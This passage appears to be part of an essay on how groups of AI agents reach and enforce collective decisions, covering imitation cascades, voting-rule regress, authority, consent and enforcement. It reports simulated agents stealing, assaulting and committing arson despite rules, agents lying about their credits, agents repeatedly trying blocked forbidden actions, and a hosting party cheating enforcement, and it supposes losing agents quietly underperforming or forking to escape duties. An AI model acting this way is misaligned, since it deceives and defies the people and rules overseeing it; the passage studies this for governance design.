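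Authority is harder to find in agreement that arises by imitation. An agent that loses a vote can ask for a recount or object that someone broke the rules. If the count was correct and everyone followed the rules, the agent has some reason to accept the result. After a cascade, there is no count to check and no rule that anyone could have broken. No agent chose the outcome for the group either, since each chose only what to say next.

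The question may still be closed, because everyone acts on one answer and nobody contests it. In AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, De Marzo compares this to groups of people who agree to something none of them would have chosen alone, and who soon treat the majority's choice as a norm they no longer question.

A defender of such agreements could reply that conventions also spread by imitation, and they still bind people. English speakers never voted to call a table a "table", yet anyone who uses a different word is making a mistake. Likewise, if eight agents are writing code in Go, the ninth has a good reason to use Go too, however the eight came to choose it.

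This seems right for choices like branch names, where agents care much more about matching than about which option they match on, so a procedure would waste time. It is less convincing when the result leaves some agents worse off. The convention gives an agent that prefers Rust a reason to write Go as long as the others do, but no reason not to try to switch the group to Rust, perhaps by starting a few copies of itself that always write Rust.

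Some conventions have more behind them. As *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) notes, researchers generally use "norm" for a convention that a group reinforces with social regulation or the threat of sanctions. If the other agents started rejecting code in any language but Go, the Rust agent would have a further reason to conform. It could still fairly ask who had decided on the penalty. (A convention about *how* to settle disputes is a different matter, and may be one source of a procedure's authority.)

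A stable convention can also be objectionable. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents played competing sellers who could not message one another. They matched prices to the penny by watching a public list of offers, and kept prices up at the buyers' expense.

### Telling a decision from a cascade

An observer who finds nine agents writing Go can start by checking when each agent committed to its choice. If each submitted a sealed ballot before seeing any other, they weren't imitating one another, although running on the same model may still have led them to vote alike. If they spoke in turn, the observer can compare each agent's public message with a ranking it gave privately beforehand. In the cascade at the start of this section, four agents would favor Rust in their private rankings and nine would favor it in their public messages.

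Sealed ballots protect against imitation but don't help agents share what they know. In the hidden-profile tasks, voting before any discussion would probably have failed too, because the facts known to everyone favoured the wrong option. A group whose members hold different facts should probably have each agent list what it knows before anyone states a preference, and then collect sealed ballots.

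The observer can also rerun the meeting from the agents' saved states, which is impossible with people. If the agents speak in a different order, a cascade may produce a different winner, whereas counting a fixed set of ballots under an agreed rule gives the same winner in any order. El and colleagues ran each of their communities four times with the same members, connections and question. Only the randomness of the models' answers differed, yet the runs often took different courses. For example, an initial majority might survive in one run and collapse in another.

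Reruns that all end the same way are weaker evidence than they look. The groups of 1,000 GPT-4o agents settled on the same word every time, although their members had started with no preference. It therefore helps to change the agents' starting opinions as well as their order. Yang did this with estimates on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared where each group started with where it finished. In Yang's model, the final average is

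(1 − κ) × the starting average + κ × the model's own belief,

where κ runs from 0, if only the starting opinions matter, to 1, if they make no difference. When the question was how much of the Earth's surface is water, groups of Qwen agents finished at about 71% whether they had started at 15% or 90%. Groups of DeepSeek agents stayed close to wherever they had started.

Yang designed the test to distinguish real social influence from a model's built-in beliefs, neither of which amounts to a decision. But if a result stays the same whatever the members' opinions are, the members can't have chosen it together. For the nine agents, the observer could change a few rankings and check whether the winner changes when it should under the agreed rule.

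Finally, the observer can ask each agent separately what would have made a different language win. After a ranked-pairs vote on the first profile, all nine could answer that Rust would have won if one of the two Go agents had ranked it first. After a cascade, an agent could say only that it wrote Go because the others did.

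## Settling who may choose the rule

On the first profile, plurality elects Rust, a runoff elects TypeScript and head-to-head voting elects Go, so choosing between these rules amounts to choosing the language. Suppose the nine agents haven't agreed on a rule in advance and now put the rule itself to a vote. Each agent ranks the rules by the languages they would elect:

| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
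|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Plurality | Head-to-head | Runoff |
| 3 | Runoff | Head-to-head | Plurality |
| 2 | Head-to-head | Runoff | Plurality |

These ballots follow the same pattern as the first profile, but they rank voting rules instead of languages. Plurality wins if the agents count the ballots by plurality, the runoff wins if they hold a runoff, and head-to-head voting wins if they compare the rules head to head. A vote on how to choose the rule would produce the same table, and so would every further vote on how to vote.

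The developers of the programming language Python ran into this regress in 2018, when its creator, Guido van Rossum, gave up his role as final decision-maker and they had to vote on a new form of governance. A working group picked ranked-choice voting. Others objected, so the developers held a poll on the voting method. The poll used approval voting, and this drew more objections. In *If you care about the voting method, please vote ; -)*, Peters (2018) urged colleagues to take part anyway because "we really don't have the time to pursue infinite regress to its end".

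Of the 65 developers on the forum, 25 voted, and 21 of them accepted a Condorcet method, which elects the option that beats all others head to head. The organisers changed the rule accordingly. One developer complained that they had skipped the poll because nobody had said it might change anything. Others replied that the poll had never been binding and only confirmed what the discussion had already made clear.

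### When the regress ends by itself

The regress is often harmless. Suppose the nine agents' list of rules has the Borda count in place of the runoff. The Borda count and head-to-head voting both elect Go, plurality elects Rust, and five agents prefer Go to Rust. If those five all rank the Borda count first and plurality last, and the four Rust agents rank the Borda count second, then the Borda count wins under all three rules, and further votes on procedure would change nothing.

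In *Plurality, borda count, or anti-plurality* (2017), Suzuki and Horita calculated how often this happens with three options, a very large electorate and random rankings. They considered plurality, the Borda count and anti-plurality, which elects the option with the fewest last places, and assumed that voters judge a rule only by its result. In more than 98% of cases, the regress can end with all three rules leading to the same option. In nearly all the others, each rule elects a different option and then elects itself at every level, as in the table above.

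The nine agents escaped that deadlock only because someone replaced one rule on the list. Whoever draws up the list of rules therefore has the same kind of power as whoever draws up the list of options.

### Ways to stop it

If agents choose the rule before they know which option they will want, they can't pick a rule to make that option win. Philosophers call this choosing behind a *veil of ignorance*. But agents may already know too much. If the Rust company knows that its four agents will be the largest group but that most others dislike Rust, it has a reason to favour plurality before anyone submits a ranking. With AI agents, an organiser could avoid this by asking fresh instances to choose a rule before telling them which company they will serve, though the companies would still have to accept the result.

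Unanimous consent also ends the regress. *And the loser is... Plurality Voting* (Laslier, 2011) describes a workshop at which 22 voting specialists voted on the best rule for electing a town's mayor. They used approval voting because someone suggested it and nobody objected. Approval voting won with support from 15 of the 22, and plurality got no votes. Consent was easy because the participants had little at stake and no clear idea of which rule would win. The nine agents can't rely on such consent once they know one another's rankings, because every rule on their list then has opponents.

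An outside party can impose a rule. Experimenters usually do this, even when they study self-government. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents that share a fishery write their own laws as short programs and vote on them, but the researchers designed the voting procedure and the software that checks each law before the vote. For the nine agents, the three companies are the obvious parties to impose a rule, but they would first have to agree among themselves.

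A group can instead adopt an existing rule as its default. According to *Python gets a new governance model* (Edge, 2018), the Python developers chose a Condorcet method partly because Debian, another software project, had used one for years. The governance model that won the vote, Python's *PEP 8016* (2018), also took many of its details from an existing project and listed "Be boring" among its main goals. An old rule has the advantage that nobody designed it to suit the current rankings. But somebody still has to choose which precedent to follow, because other rules, such as plurality, also have many precedents.

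Finally, the agents could draw a rule at random. If the draw includes plurality, the runoff and head-to-head voting, each language has a one-in-three chance. But if someone adds ranked-choice voting, which also elects TypeScript, TypeScript's chance rises to one half.

The most practical solution for the nine agents is probably for the three companies to agree on an established rule, such as ranked pairs, before they know what the options will be. Each company would then have little reason to refuse, and the losers would have a reason to accept the result that they would lack if the rule were chosen afterwards.

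### Rules that would not vote to replace themselves

Agents that agree on a rule may later vote to replace it. Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a rule *self-stable* if no alternative could get enough votes under that rule to replace it. They study groups that vote on whether to change the status quo, where the rule is a quota, the number of votes a change needs. Voters don't yet know what changes will come up, but they know how likely each voter is to favour a change.

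In one example, six of ten voters each have a 99% chance of wanting any change, and the other four each have a 1% chance. The six prefer a quota of four votes. If exactly three voters want a change, they are almost certainly three of the six, so each of the six is slightly more likely to oppose the change than want it. If exactly four want it, each of the six probably wants it. By similar reasoning, the other four voters prefer a quota of eight.

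In a group of ten, a simple majority is six votes. That quota isn't self-stable, because the six can lower it to four. A quota of four isn't self-stable either, because the other four voters can then raise it. Only quotas of seven and eight last, because neither the six nor the four can change them alone.

Some groups have no self-stable quota. In a group of five, suppose three voters want a quota of two, one wants three and one wants four. If the quota is three, the first three voters can lower it to two. If it is two, the other two voters can raise it back to three. If it is four, four of the five would vote to lower it, and everyone would vote to change a quota of one or five.

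The solution is to have a separate rule for changing the rule. Barberà and Jackson prove that a simple majority for ordinary decisions is always self-stable if changing it takes unanimity, because at least one voter will oppose raising the quota and at least one will oppose lowering it. But one voter can then block a change that everyone else wants. Requiring two thirds is more flexible but doesn't always keep the majority rule stable. In an example with 16 voters, 11 of them, just over two thirds, would lower the quota for ordinary decisions below a majority.

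An amendment rule that is easier to meet than the ordinary rule is risky, because a majority too small to pass a measure can still lower the threshold for passing it. Until 2000, California required a two-thirds vote to approve certain school bonds and taxes, but a simple majority could change that requirement. That year, 53.4% of voters lowered it to 55%.

These results assume that all votes count equally. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) also considers rules that give some voters more power than others. If every voter is equally likely to be for or against each proposal, independently of the rest, and voters who are indifferent about a change of rule may vote for it, only a dictatorship is sure to survive a vote to replace it. The dictator has no reason to vote for a different system, so self-stability is a poor test of whether a rule is fair. Self-stability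 also wouldn't help the nine agents choose between plurality, the runoff and head-to-head voting, because each elects itself on the first profile.

Gafni also doubts that a separate amendment rule offers much protection. Ordinary votes can decide budgets, appointments and emergency measures, and a majority that controls these may be able to make the amendment rule ineffective. For example, five of the nine agents might use an ordinary vote to remove the other four from the list of voters, then change the rule unanimously. The amendment rule therefore also has to cover the list of voters. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) goes further and proposes that machinery separate from the agents enforce the rules that are harder to amend.

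### What models do when nobody has chosen the rule

People often ask a single AI model to find an option that suits everyone, without saying how it should weigh their preferences. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested what models do in this position. Each case had two users, who had rated the same five options. One of the examples was:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
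| "You" | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| "Other" | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower of the two | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

A *sum rule* picks C, which has the highest total. A *least-misery rule* picks D, which has the highest score from its less satisfied user. Both rules are standard in software that makes recommendations to groups.

Du used 2,000 sets of ratings, half randomly generated and half taken from real people's film ratings. The two rules disagreed in 1,200 of these sets. Du gave every set to three models under three instructions, which produced 18,000 responses. In the first instruction, the user only asked for a joint recommendation. In the second, the user kept the choice of how to trade off the preferences and told the model to check back if reasonable approaches led to different options. In the third, the user let the model choose a reasonable approach and asked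 it to explain that approach briefly.

The first three columns of results show how often each model committed to one option when the rules disagreed. The last two show how often it picked the sum rule's option when it had permission to choose the approach:

| Model | Nothing said | User keeps choice | Model may choose | Sum option, random ratings | Sum option, film ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
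| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3% | 0.08% | 100% | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.9% | 0% | 100% | 52.8% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.1% | 0% | 100% | 81.0% | 86.0% |

The models followed explicit statements of who could choose. When the user kept the choice, the models almost always explained which option each approach led to and asked which approach to use. Under the same instruction, when both users had the same favourite, the models recommended it in 82.8% to 100% of cases, so they weren't just refusing to answer.

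The models were less consistent when the users had different favourites but the two rules picked the same option. Claude committed in 65.3% of these cases, Qwen in 20.3% and GPT in 1.0%. GPT's low rate is defensible, since another reasonable rule might have picked a different option.

When nobody had said who could choose the rule, the models' answers rarely addressed that question. The models usually just recommended an option, although their answers under the other instruction show that they could detect the conflict between the rules. A group that asks an AI mediator for "the fairest option" is therefore likely to get an answer without first learning that other fair methods would have given a different one.

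Giving a model permission to choose the rule also did not settle the result. The three models differed widely in how often they picked the sum rule's option, although all of them applied both rules without error in 1,500 tests when told which one to use. Repeating an identical prompt that did not say who could choose changed the selected option in 8.0% of cases for GPT, 10.0% for Qwen and 20.4% for Claude. If the nine agents asked a tenth to settle the matter, the language could therefore depend on which model they chose and partly on chance.

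In the experiment, the model consulted one of the two parties. In the example above, "You" rates D at 4 and C at 1, so this user gains by choosing the least-misery rule. Asking the user is better than deciding silently, but it can give one side control of the result. The cases were also simple, with two users, numerical ratings and a single exchange, and the models had no stake in the outcome. An agent that stood to lose from one of the rules might be less willing to hand back the choice.

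### What to write down before the vote

The Python developers eventually put their procedure in writing, in *PEP 8001* (Cannon, Heimes and colleagues, 2018). Their document and their difficulties suggest what a designer should settle before any agent submits a ranking:

- **Who chooses the rule, and by when.** This includes whether a poll about the rule is binding, which the Python developers hadn't made clear.
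- **Who may vote, and on what.** The Python developers froze the text of all seven proposals when voting opened.
- **What a ballot looks like.** Theirs had to rank every option, allowed ties, and was secret and final.
- **How to count.** This includes what to do about missing ballots and ties.
- **How to decline all the options.** The Python ballot included "Further discussion", which voters could rank above any proposal they thought was worse than waiting.
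- **How to change the procedure.** Python's *PEP 13* (2018), which contains the governance rules that came out of the vote, requires two thirds of the votes cast by the core team. The elected council can't change the document by itself. For a group of agents, it would be wise to add that no change applies to a vote already under way.

The procedure also has to produce a result. Cannon and colleagues provided that if there was a tie or a cycle, the developers would vote again on the options involved until one won. They never needed this, because one proposal beat all the others. On the second profile, however, voting again would give the nine agents the same cycle unless one of them changed its ranking. Nine agents can produce only 2,002 different sets of strict rankings of three languages, if it doesn't matter who cast which ballot, so a short program could check beforehand that the procedure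 gives a result for each one.

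## Giving the outcome authority over those who lost

Suppose the three companies behind the nine agents agreed on a runoff before anyone submitted a ranking, which avoids an endless series of votes on how to vote. On the first profile, TypeScript beats Rust 5–4. The count is correct and every agent has the same record of it. The four Rust agents now have to write in the language they ranked last. Any of them could point out that six of the nine agents preferred Go to TypeScript, and ask why it should accept the result.

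Waldron (2014), in *Five to Four*, asks the same question about courts that decide cases by bare majorities. He holds that a procedure is legitimate only if the way it reaches a result gives the losers a reason to accept that result, even if they still think it is wrong.

### Complying and being bound

A procedure has authority *in fact* if the members generally follow its results because they regard them as binding. It has authority *by right* if the members ought to follow its results. An observer can find evidence of authority in fact by watching what the members do, but showing that a procedure has authority by right requires an argument for why they ought to follow its results.

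The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that authority by right can also be stronger or weaker. The group might be justified in rejecting Rust code even if no agent had a duty to write TypeScript. It might also be able to create that duty by announcing the result. The Rust agents might even owe that duty to the other agents, who could then demand compliance.

Most theorists agree that a legitimate authority gives people *content-independent* reasons, which depend on a directive's source rather than its merits. The fact that TypeScript won a vote is such a reason, because a win would have supported Rust just as well, whereas TypeScript's good libraries are a reason to use only TypeScript.

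Many theorists, following the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, add that these reasons are *pre-emptive*, meaning that they replace some of the other reasons instead of competing with them. If the result were just one more reason to use TypeScript, an agent that felt strongly enough about Rust would still write Rust. Pre-emption can have limits, though. A manager's instruction may override an employee's view of what is efficient but not a warning that the task is dangerous. Similarly, the vote could override an agent's opinion about which language is quicker to write, but not its discovery that a TypeScript library leaks users' passwords.

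The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff denied that anyone could have this kind of authority. He argued in 1970 that a rational person must act on their own assessment of right and wrong in every case, and that obeying an order because someone gave it violates this duty. The only exception he allowed in theory was a direct democracy in which every decision is unanimous, so no one is outvoted.

Wolff's argument would matter if an agent that favored Rust thought using TypeScript would put the program's users at risk, though it sounds excessive for a choice of programming language. One reply is that an agent can judge for itself that it will act better overall by following a procedure than by deciding each case alone. Another is that acting well matters more than acting on one's own reasoning. Both replies show that a vote could bind the losers, but further argument is needed to show that this vote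 does.

### Ending the dispute

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people who disagree must accept an arbitrator's judgment in place of their own, or their quarrel will go on and may turn violent. If each of the nine agents followed its own judgment, the group would produce parts of three programs that don't fit together. On this view, the Rust agents should write TypeScript because a common language is better than none.

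This argument supports any method that ends the dispute. If a TypeScript agent had locked the others out of the code repository, they would have the same reason to go along. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff describes a "Hobbesian democrat" who values voting because it treats people as equals but thinks the duty to obey comes only from the need for order. For such a person, a vote has no more authority than a king who keeps order equally well. Hobbes could accept this and answer that people in danger can't be choosy. But the nine agents risk only some wasted code, so the need for order gives them a much weaker reason to obey.

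The political scientist Adam Przeworski has made a cruder argument for voting, that a vote forecasts who would win a fight. He assumes that everyone is equally strong. Waldron finds this argument weak even for elections. It is weaker still for AI agents, because four agents whose company owns the servers are stronger than five whose companies don't.

David Hume compared conventions to two men rowing a boat. Each pulls his oar because he expects the other to, though neither has promised anything. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people form such shared expectations when they can't talk. When he asked people where they would try to meet someone in New York, many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station because it stood out. A vote can make one language stand out in the same way.

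As with agreement by imitation, this gives the losers a reason to comply only while the expectation lasts. Suppose a Rust agent values a program written entirely in TypeScript at 4, one written entirely in Rust at 10 and a mixture at 0. If the others will write TypeScript whatever it does, it should do the same. But if holding out has a probability *q* of making them all switch to Rust, it is worth 10*q* on average, which is more than 4 if *q* is above 0.4.

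One reply is that the agents coordinate on the procedure as well as on each result. If they will use it for hundreds of later choices, an agent that breaks it now may lose a procedure that would often have worked in its favour. This reply is weaker for an agent that will shut down when the program is finished, unless its company expects to use the procedure again.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that every legal system rests on a *rule of recognition*, the standard officials use to identify what counts as law. The rule exists because officials follow it and criticise one another for departing from it. For the nine agents, the equivalent would be a rule that the option that wins the agreed count is the group's decision. An agent that has held others to earlier results under this rule can't consistently deny that the group has chosen TypeScript.

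An agent that lost can still ask why it should comply. A criminal gang may have an accepted rule about whose orders count, but that rule doesn't give anyone outside the gang a duty to obey. Hart answered that he was describing law, not justifying obedience, and that people may accept a legal system out of habit or self-interest. His account helps establish what the agents have decided, but a duty on the losers to comply would need a further justification.

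### Doing better by following the result

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, describes the problem as how it could be justified to subject one's will to someone else's. His own answer, the *service conception*, combines three claims:

- *Dependence*: an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.
- *Normal justification*: the usual way to show that it has authority over someone is to show that they would act on those reasons better by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment.
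- *Pre-emption*: its directives replace those reasons.

A Rust agent has reason to want a working program, because its company needs one. If following the vote is the best way to get one, the vote has authority over that agent. On this account, authority depends on the person and the question, so the vote might not bind an agent that could reliably tell that TypeScript would make the project fail.

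Some critics think it is irrational to ignore the facts of a case in order to follow a rule or an authority. Raz replied that people should depart from a directive only when it is clearly mistaken, and that they can often see a clear mistake without reconsidering everything. On this view, the Rust agents would not have to compare languages again each time they wrote a file.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano raises a harder objection, using an example adapted from Bernard Williams. George, an opponent of the Nazis, agrees to run their chemical weapons factory because he would do it worse than anyone else. He acts on his own reasons better by obeying their orders, since this helps him slow down production. The Nazis seem to pass Raz's test, but it is perverse to say that they have authority over him. To repair the test, Nathan Adams proposes that an authority must also be trustworthy and take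 responsibility for its power over others. The Rust agents might likewise have good reason to go along with a rigged vote, for instance to limit the damage, without the vote having any authority.

### An equal say

Many people would defend majority voting as quick and decisive. Waldron points out that tossing a coin is quicker. People who find that absurd usually object that a coin ignores the arguments or is unfair, so their case for voting must rest on something besides efficiency. (Voting does have one practical advantage here. A second toss may well reverse the first, while a majority is more likely to hold.)

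One democratic argument is that people who disagree owe equal respect to each other's opinions. Waldron defends a version of this argument for legislatures. If a Rust agent ignores the vote, it seems to put its own opinion above those of the five agents that outvoted it.

Viehoff thinks this misdescribes what the loser is doing. The agent's reason for writing Rust might be that Rust programs run faster, not that it believes they do. If they didn't, it wouldn't have this reason, even if it believed they did. So it isn't giving its own opinion a status that it denies to the others'.

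Christiano's version relies on equality that everyone can see. People can be wrong about one another's interests, and they disagree about what treats everyone equally, so even a fair policy can seem insulting to those who opposed it. Giving each person an equal vote treats everyone equally in a way that the losers can also recognise. Someone who then ignores the result publicly treats the others as inferiors.

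Viehoff objects that respecting people's capacity for judgment means letting them form and express opinions, which doesn't require doing what they say. He adds that majority rule gives each person a small share of control over everyone else and takes away most of their control over themselves. In a group of nine, each agent has only a ninth of the say over everyone's work, including its own. Christiano could answer that no agent was entitled to sole control of a shared program. That answer seems right for the choice of language, but it wouldn't justify a vote on how each agent organises its private notes.

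Viehoff's own argument starts from the idea that people who want to treat each other as equals should not act on certain considerations. Someone whose spouse has just gone to hospital should visit at once, without first weighing up work errands. Similarly, friends or fellow citizens shouldn't use superior power to get what they want from one another. When they disagree about how to coordinate, they often need a procedure to keep power from deciding the outcome. The three companies would not be deciding as equals if the one with the most computing power could impose its language, and they avoid this by following an equal vote.

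On this view, the outcome has authority because nobody has more say than anyone else, so the argument may apply to drawing lots as well as to voting, as Viehoff acknowledges. The argument also depends on relationships that are valuable in themselves, like those between friends. Nine instances that will shut down after the project may have no such relationship.

The companies have a better claim to equality than the agents, but the runoff gave them four, three and two votes. With one vote each, they would have preferred Go to TypeScript 2–1. Like judges, the agents decide for others. Waldron finds it hard to extend arguments from political equality to judges, because giving nine judges an equal say doesn't give an equal say to the hundreds of millions of people who live under their rulings.

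### Fairness with a tendency to be right

David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that fairness isn't enough to give a decision authority, because then a coin toss would have as much authority as a vote. Being right isn't enough either, because then experts should rule, and people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. He proposed using a procedure that tends to do better than chance, as long as every reasonable point of view could accept that it does. Like a jury verdict, the outcome can then bind people even when it is mistaken.

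A 5–4 vote puts this idea under strain. Suppose the nine agents are choosing between two answers that are equally likely to be correct beforehand, and each agent is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. If five votes go one way and four the other, the probability that the five are right is

(0.6⁵ × 0.4⁴) / (0.6⁵ × 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵ × 0.6⁴) = 0.6.

In a 5–4 decision, eight of the votes cancel out, so the result is no more reliable than a single agent's vote. A 7–2 majority would be right 88% of the time and a unanimous group 97%.

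Estlund could reply that the authority belongs to the procedure, which gives the right answer about 73% of the time over all possible votes. A losing agent can accept that and still know that this vote was close. It may also doubt that the other voters are right more often than not. Waldron notes that American liberals and conservatives each expect at least four Supreme Court justices to get most important questions wrong, so appealing to the justices' competence won't reconcile the losers to the outcome.

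The word "reasonable" is also a problem. If it covers almost everyone, they probably won't all accept the same procedure. If it covers only people who would accept the procedure, those excluded can fairly ask who decided what counts as reasonable. And to the extent that the choice between Rust and TypeScript is a matter of taste, there is no correct answer for the procedure to find.

None of these theories gives a Rust agent a conclusive duty to write TypeScript because of a 5–4 vote alone. The agent has a good practical reason to use the same language as the others, and equality may add to it. The strongest reason is probably that its company agreed to the runoff before anyone knew the result.

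### Consent, copies and exit

According to John Locke and some later philosophers, only consent can give one person authority over another. Consent works much like a promise, except that it also gives someone else the power to create further duties. The Rust company gave its consent openly. If the agents have standing of their own, they may need to consent too.

Silence can sometimes count as consent, as when a chair proposes a date for a meeting and nobody objects. The philosopher A. John Simmons holds that it counts only if everyone understands what silence means, knows how and when to object, and can object easily and without suffering too much for it. A group of agents could meet these conditions by letting each member decline to take part before voting opens.

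Hume doubted that people consent to a government merely by staying in its territory. He compared them to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. An agent whose operator will shut it down if it refuses to join may be in a similar position, if being shut down is a loss to it. Hume's example isn't conclusive, because some promises made to avoid a terrible outcome do bind, such as a soldier's promise to stop fighting if the enemy spares him.

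Being able to leave makes staying look more like consent. But it also weakens Hobbes's argument, because the Rust agents could copy the code and write their own program. If they can do that after every defeat, they have accepted little obligation. The group could allow exit before each vote and require those who stay to finish the work that the vote covers.

An agent might also try to escape a decision by restarting under another name. The constitution for the simulated towns in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) lets agents rename, change or fork themselves (continue as several versions), but their responsibilities carry over to every version unless the agents agree to cancel them.

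Copied voters undermine some sources of authority and leave others intact. Suppose the Rust agents learn that two of the five votes for TypeScript came from copies of one voter, made for the vote. They still have a practical reason to use TypeScript, because the others are writing in it. But they can no longer be told that everyone had an equal say, since one voter had three votes. The vote is also now evidence for Rust, which would have led 4–3 without the copies. And if the companies had agreed to one vote per original agent, their consent wouldn't cover this result.

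The winners could also alter the losers, which human majorities can't do so easily. The winners might retrain the Rust agents to prefer TypeScript. All nine agents would then comply willingly, but their agreement couldn't justify the retraining that produced it. The retraining would also distort the next vote, since the losers' original preferences would no longer count. Adding "the group has chosen TypeScript" to an agent's instructions is different, because it doesn't change the agent's own opinion.

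### Agents that can't bind their principals

The companies' agreement binds them only to results their agents had permission to accept. Suppose the Rust company told its agents to cooperate with the others but to spend no more than $10,000, and rewriting its code in TypeScript would cost $50,000. The agents can accept the vote as a reason to stop arguing for Rust, but they can't commit the company to the extra $40,000, because a party can consent to transfer only the powers it has.

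The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, is similar. An agent generally binds its principal only within its *actual authority*, meaning what the principal told it to do and whatever that reasonably implies. The main exception is *apparent authority*, which arises when the principal's own conduct leads others to believe the agent has permission. If the Rust company registered its agents for the vote and published no spending limit, the other companies might have a good case for holding it to the result. A principal can also *ratify* an unauthorised deal by approving it later. Lawmakers and courts developed these rules for human agents, and how they apply to AI agents is less settled.

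So a decision may bind the nine agents but not the principals they act for. The Rust agents would have a duty to the group that they could carry out only by disobeying their company. A designer can avoid most such conflicts by collecting signed mandates before the vote. Each mandate should state which questions the agent may decide, how much it may spend and which results it has to refer back to its principal. If a possible result exceeds any agent's mandate, the group can remove that option or ask the principal for permission while nobody knows who will win.

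If a principal checks its agents' mandate only after losing, it can use any gap in that mandate to veto the result. A principal that never agreed to take part has stronger grounds for rejecting the result, because a vote cast by software in its name does not by itself create a duty to the group.

### Laws that nothing enforced

Emergence AI's 2026 report *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes what agents did when they could make laws but nothing forced them to obey. The company built five simulated towns of ten agents each, with the same roles, rules and starting conditions but different models. Agents had to earn energy to survive. They could work, talk, publish and vote. They could also steal, punch one another and burn down buildings, though the rules prohibited all three.

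Any agent could propose a law at the town hall, and it passed with 70% approval. According to Akkil and colleagues, a separate administrator agent carried out some kinds of decision, such as amending the constitution or removing a member. Nothing enforced the rules about conduct. The town's police station accepted complaints, but the complaints had no effect.

| Model | Crimes | Agents alive after 15 days |
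|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |

The Grok town's agents committed their 183 crimes in about four days, before they all died. The GPT-5 Mini agents died within a week because they didn't do what they needed to survive. The crime figures come from Emergence AI, but Akkil and colleagues' breakdown by agent gives a lower total of 237 for the mixed town.

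The all-Claude town was hardly a test of whether agents who lose a vote comply with the result. Its agents added 32 articles to the constitution and committed no crimes, but of the 332 votes they cast on 58 proposals, only about seven were against. Emergence AI describes this 98% approval as a rubber stamp.

The absence of crime does not show that the votes had authority either. Violence and theft were banned before the agents passed any laws, and Claude agents may simply have been disposed to respect that ban. Akkil and colleagues counted new articles but did not measure whether the agents obeyed them. They found 18 cases, the most in any town, in which Claude agents falsely claimed to have run out of credits, the town's currency, although the rules also banned deception.

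In the mixed town, compliance seemed to depend partly on what the other agents did. One Claude agent, Kade, had committed no crimes in the all-Claude town, but here it threatened and then twice stole from a Gemini agent that had burned down its home and the library. Grok agents broke fewer rules, with violations falling from 4.6% of their actions in the all-Grok town to 0.4% in the mixed one. One would expect this if agents follow rules because others do. The figures come from one representative run of each town, though Emergence AI ran each configuration several times and found similar overall patterns. The mixed town also had only three Grok agents, and the experiment used cheaper models that are now well behind the leading ones.

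A better test of authority would follow agents that voted against a law that passed and that leaves them worse off. Researchers would compare their behavior with that of similar agents when the same law fails. If agents do what the law requires only when it passes, the result itself is probably affecting them.

### Compliance by construction

Software agents can also make breaking a decision pointless or impossible. Suppose two agents can each comply with an agreement or cheat. Each gets 3 if both comply and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so a promise to comply isn't credible.

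Now suppose each agent submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. Both could submit this one: "If the other program is identical to me, comply. Otherwise, cheat." Both programs then comply, and each agent gets 3. If one agent submits anything else, the other's program cheats and the first agent gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this a *program equilibrium* in 2004. The nine agents could likewise submit identical programs that write in the winning language only if all nine match.

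The simplest version is fragile because one extra space makes two programs count as different. Later versions have each program look for a proof that the other will cooperate. Two programs that always cheat are also in equilibrium, so the agents still have to agree on which program to submit. The agents can compare ordinary programs, but they can't check a language model this way. The commitment therefore has to constrain the model from outside, for example through a repository that accepts only TypeScript or a deposit that the agent loses if it submits anything else.

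An agent that software blocks from submitting Rust code hasn't necessarily accepted the vote. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, rebuilt the Emergence town with Grok agents and tested this kind of control. When the software blocked every forbidden action, there were no crimes in any run, but the agents kept trying, and the software had to refuse 341 attempts over 18 runs.

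Punishment worked less well than blocking. In one study, half of the repeat crimes came within about an hour of game time after the offender's last punishment. Most of the crimes came from a single agent whose instructions encouraged conflict, so the result may not hold for other agents. Two of the three researchers had designed the protocol they were testing.

Enforcement also gives power to whoever runs it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them host the system. When that host cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents and upheld all 55 of its false accusations. When every organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. For the nine agents, this means no single company should control the repository's rules.

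Even a repository that works as intended can check only what someone has specified. It can reject a file written in Rust, but it can't easily detect whether an agent that preferred Rust is writing TypeScript as well as it could. The agents that lost could pass every check while leaving out useful comments, ignoring bugs in other agents' code and working slowly. An agent that accepts the result as binding has a reason to do the parts of the job that nobody thought to check.

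## Closing the dispute and counting the cost of leaving it open

Suppose the four Rust agents accept TypeScript's 5–4 win and start writing TypeScript. They can still ask for another vote the next morning. A vote to switch to Go would pass, and the Rust agents would then need only one more supporter to replace Go with Rust. The group might never finish its program even if every agent respected every result, so it also needs a way to stop reopening the question.

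### Six ways for a dispute to end

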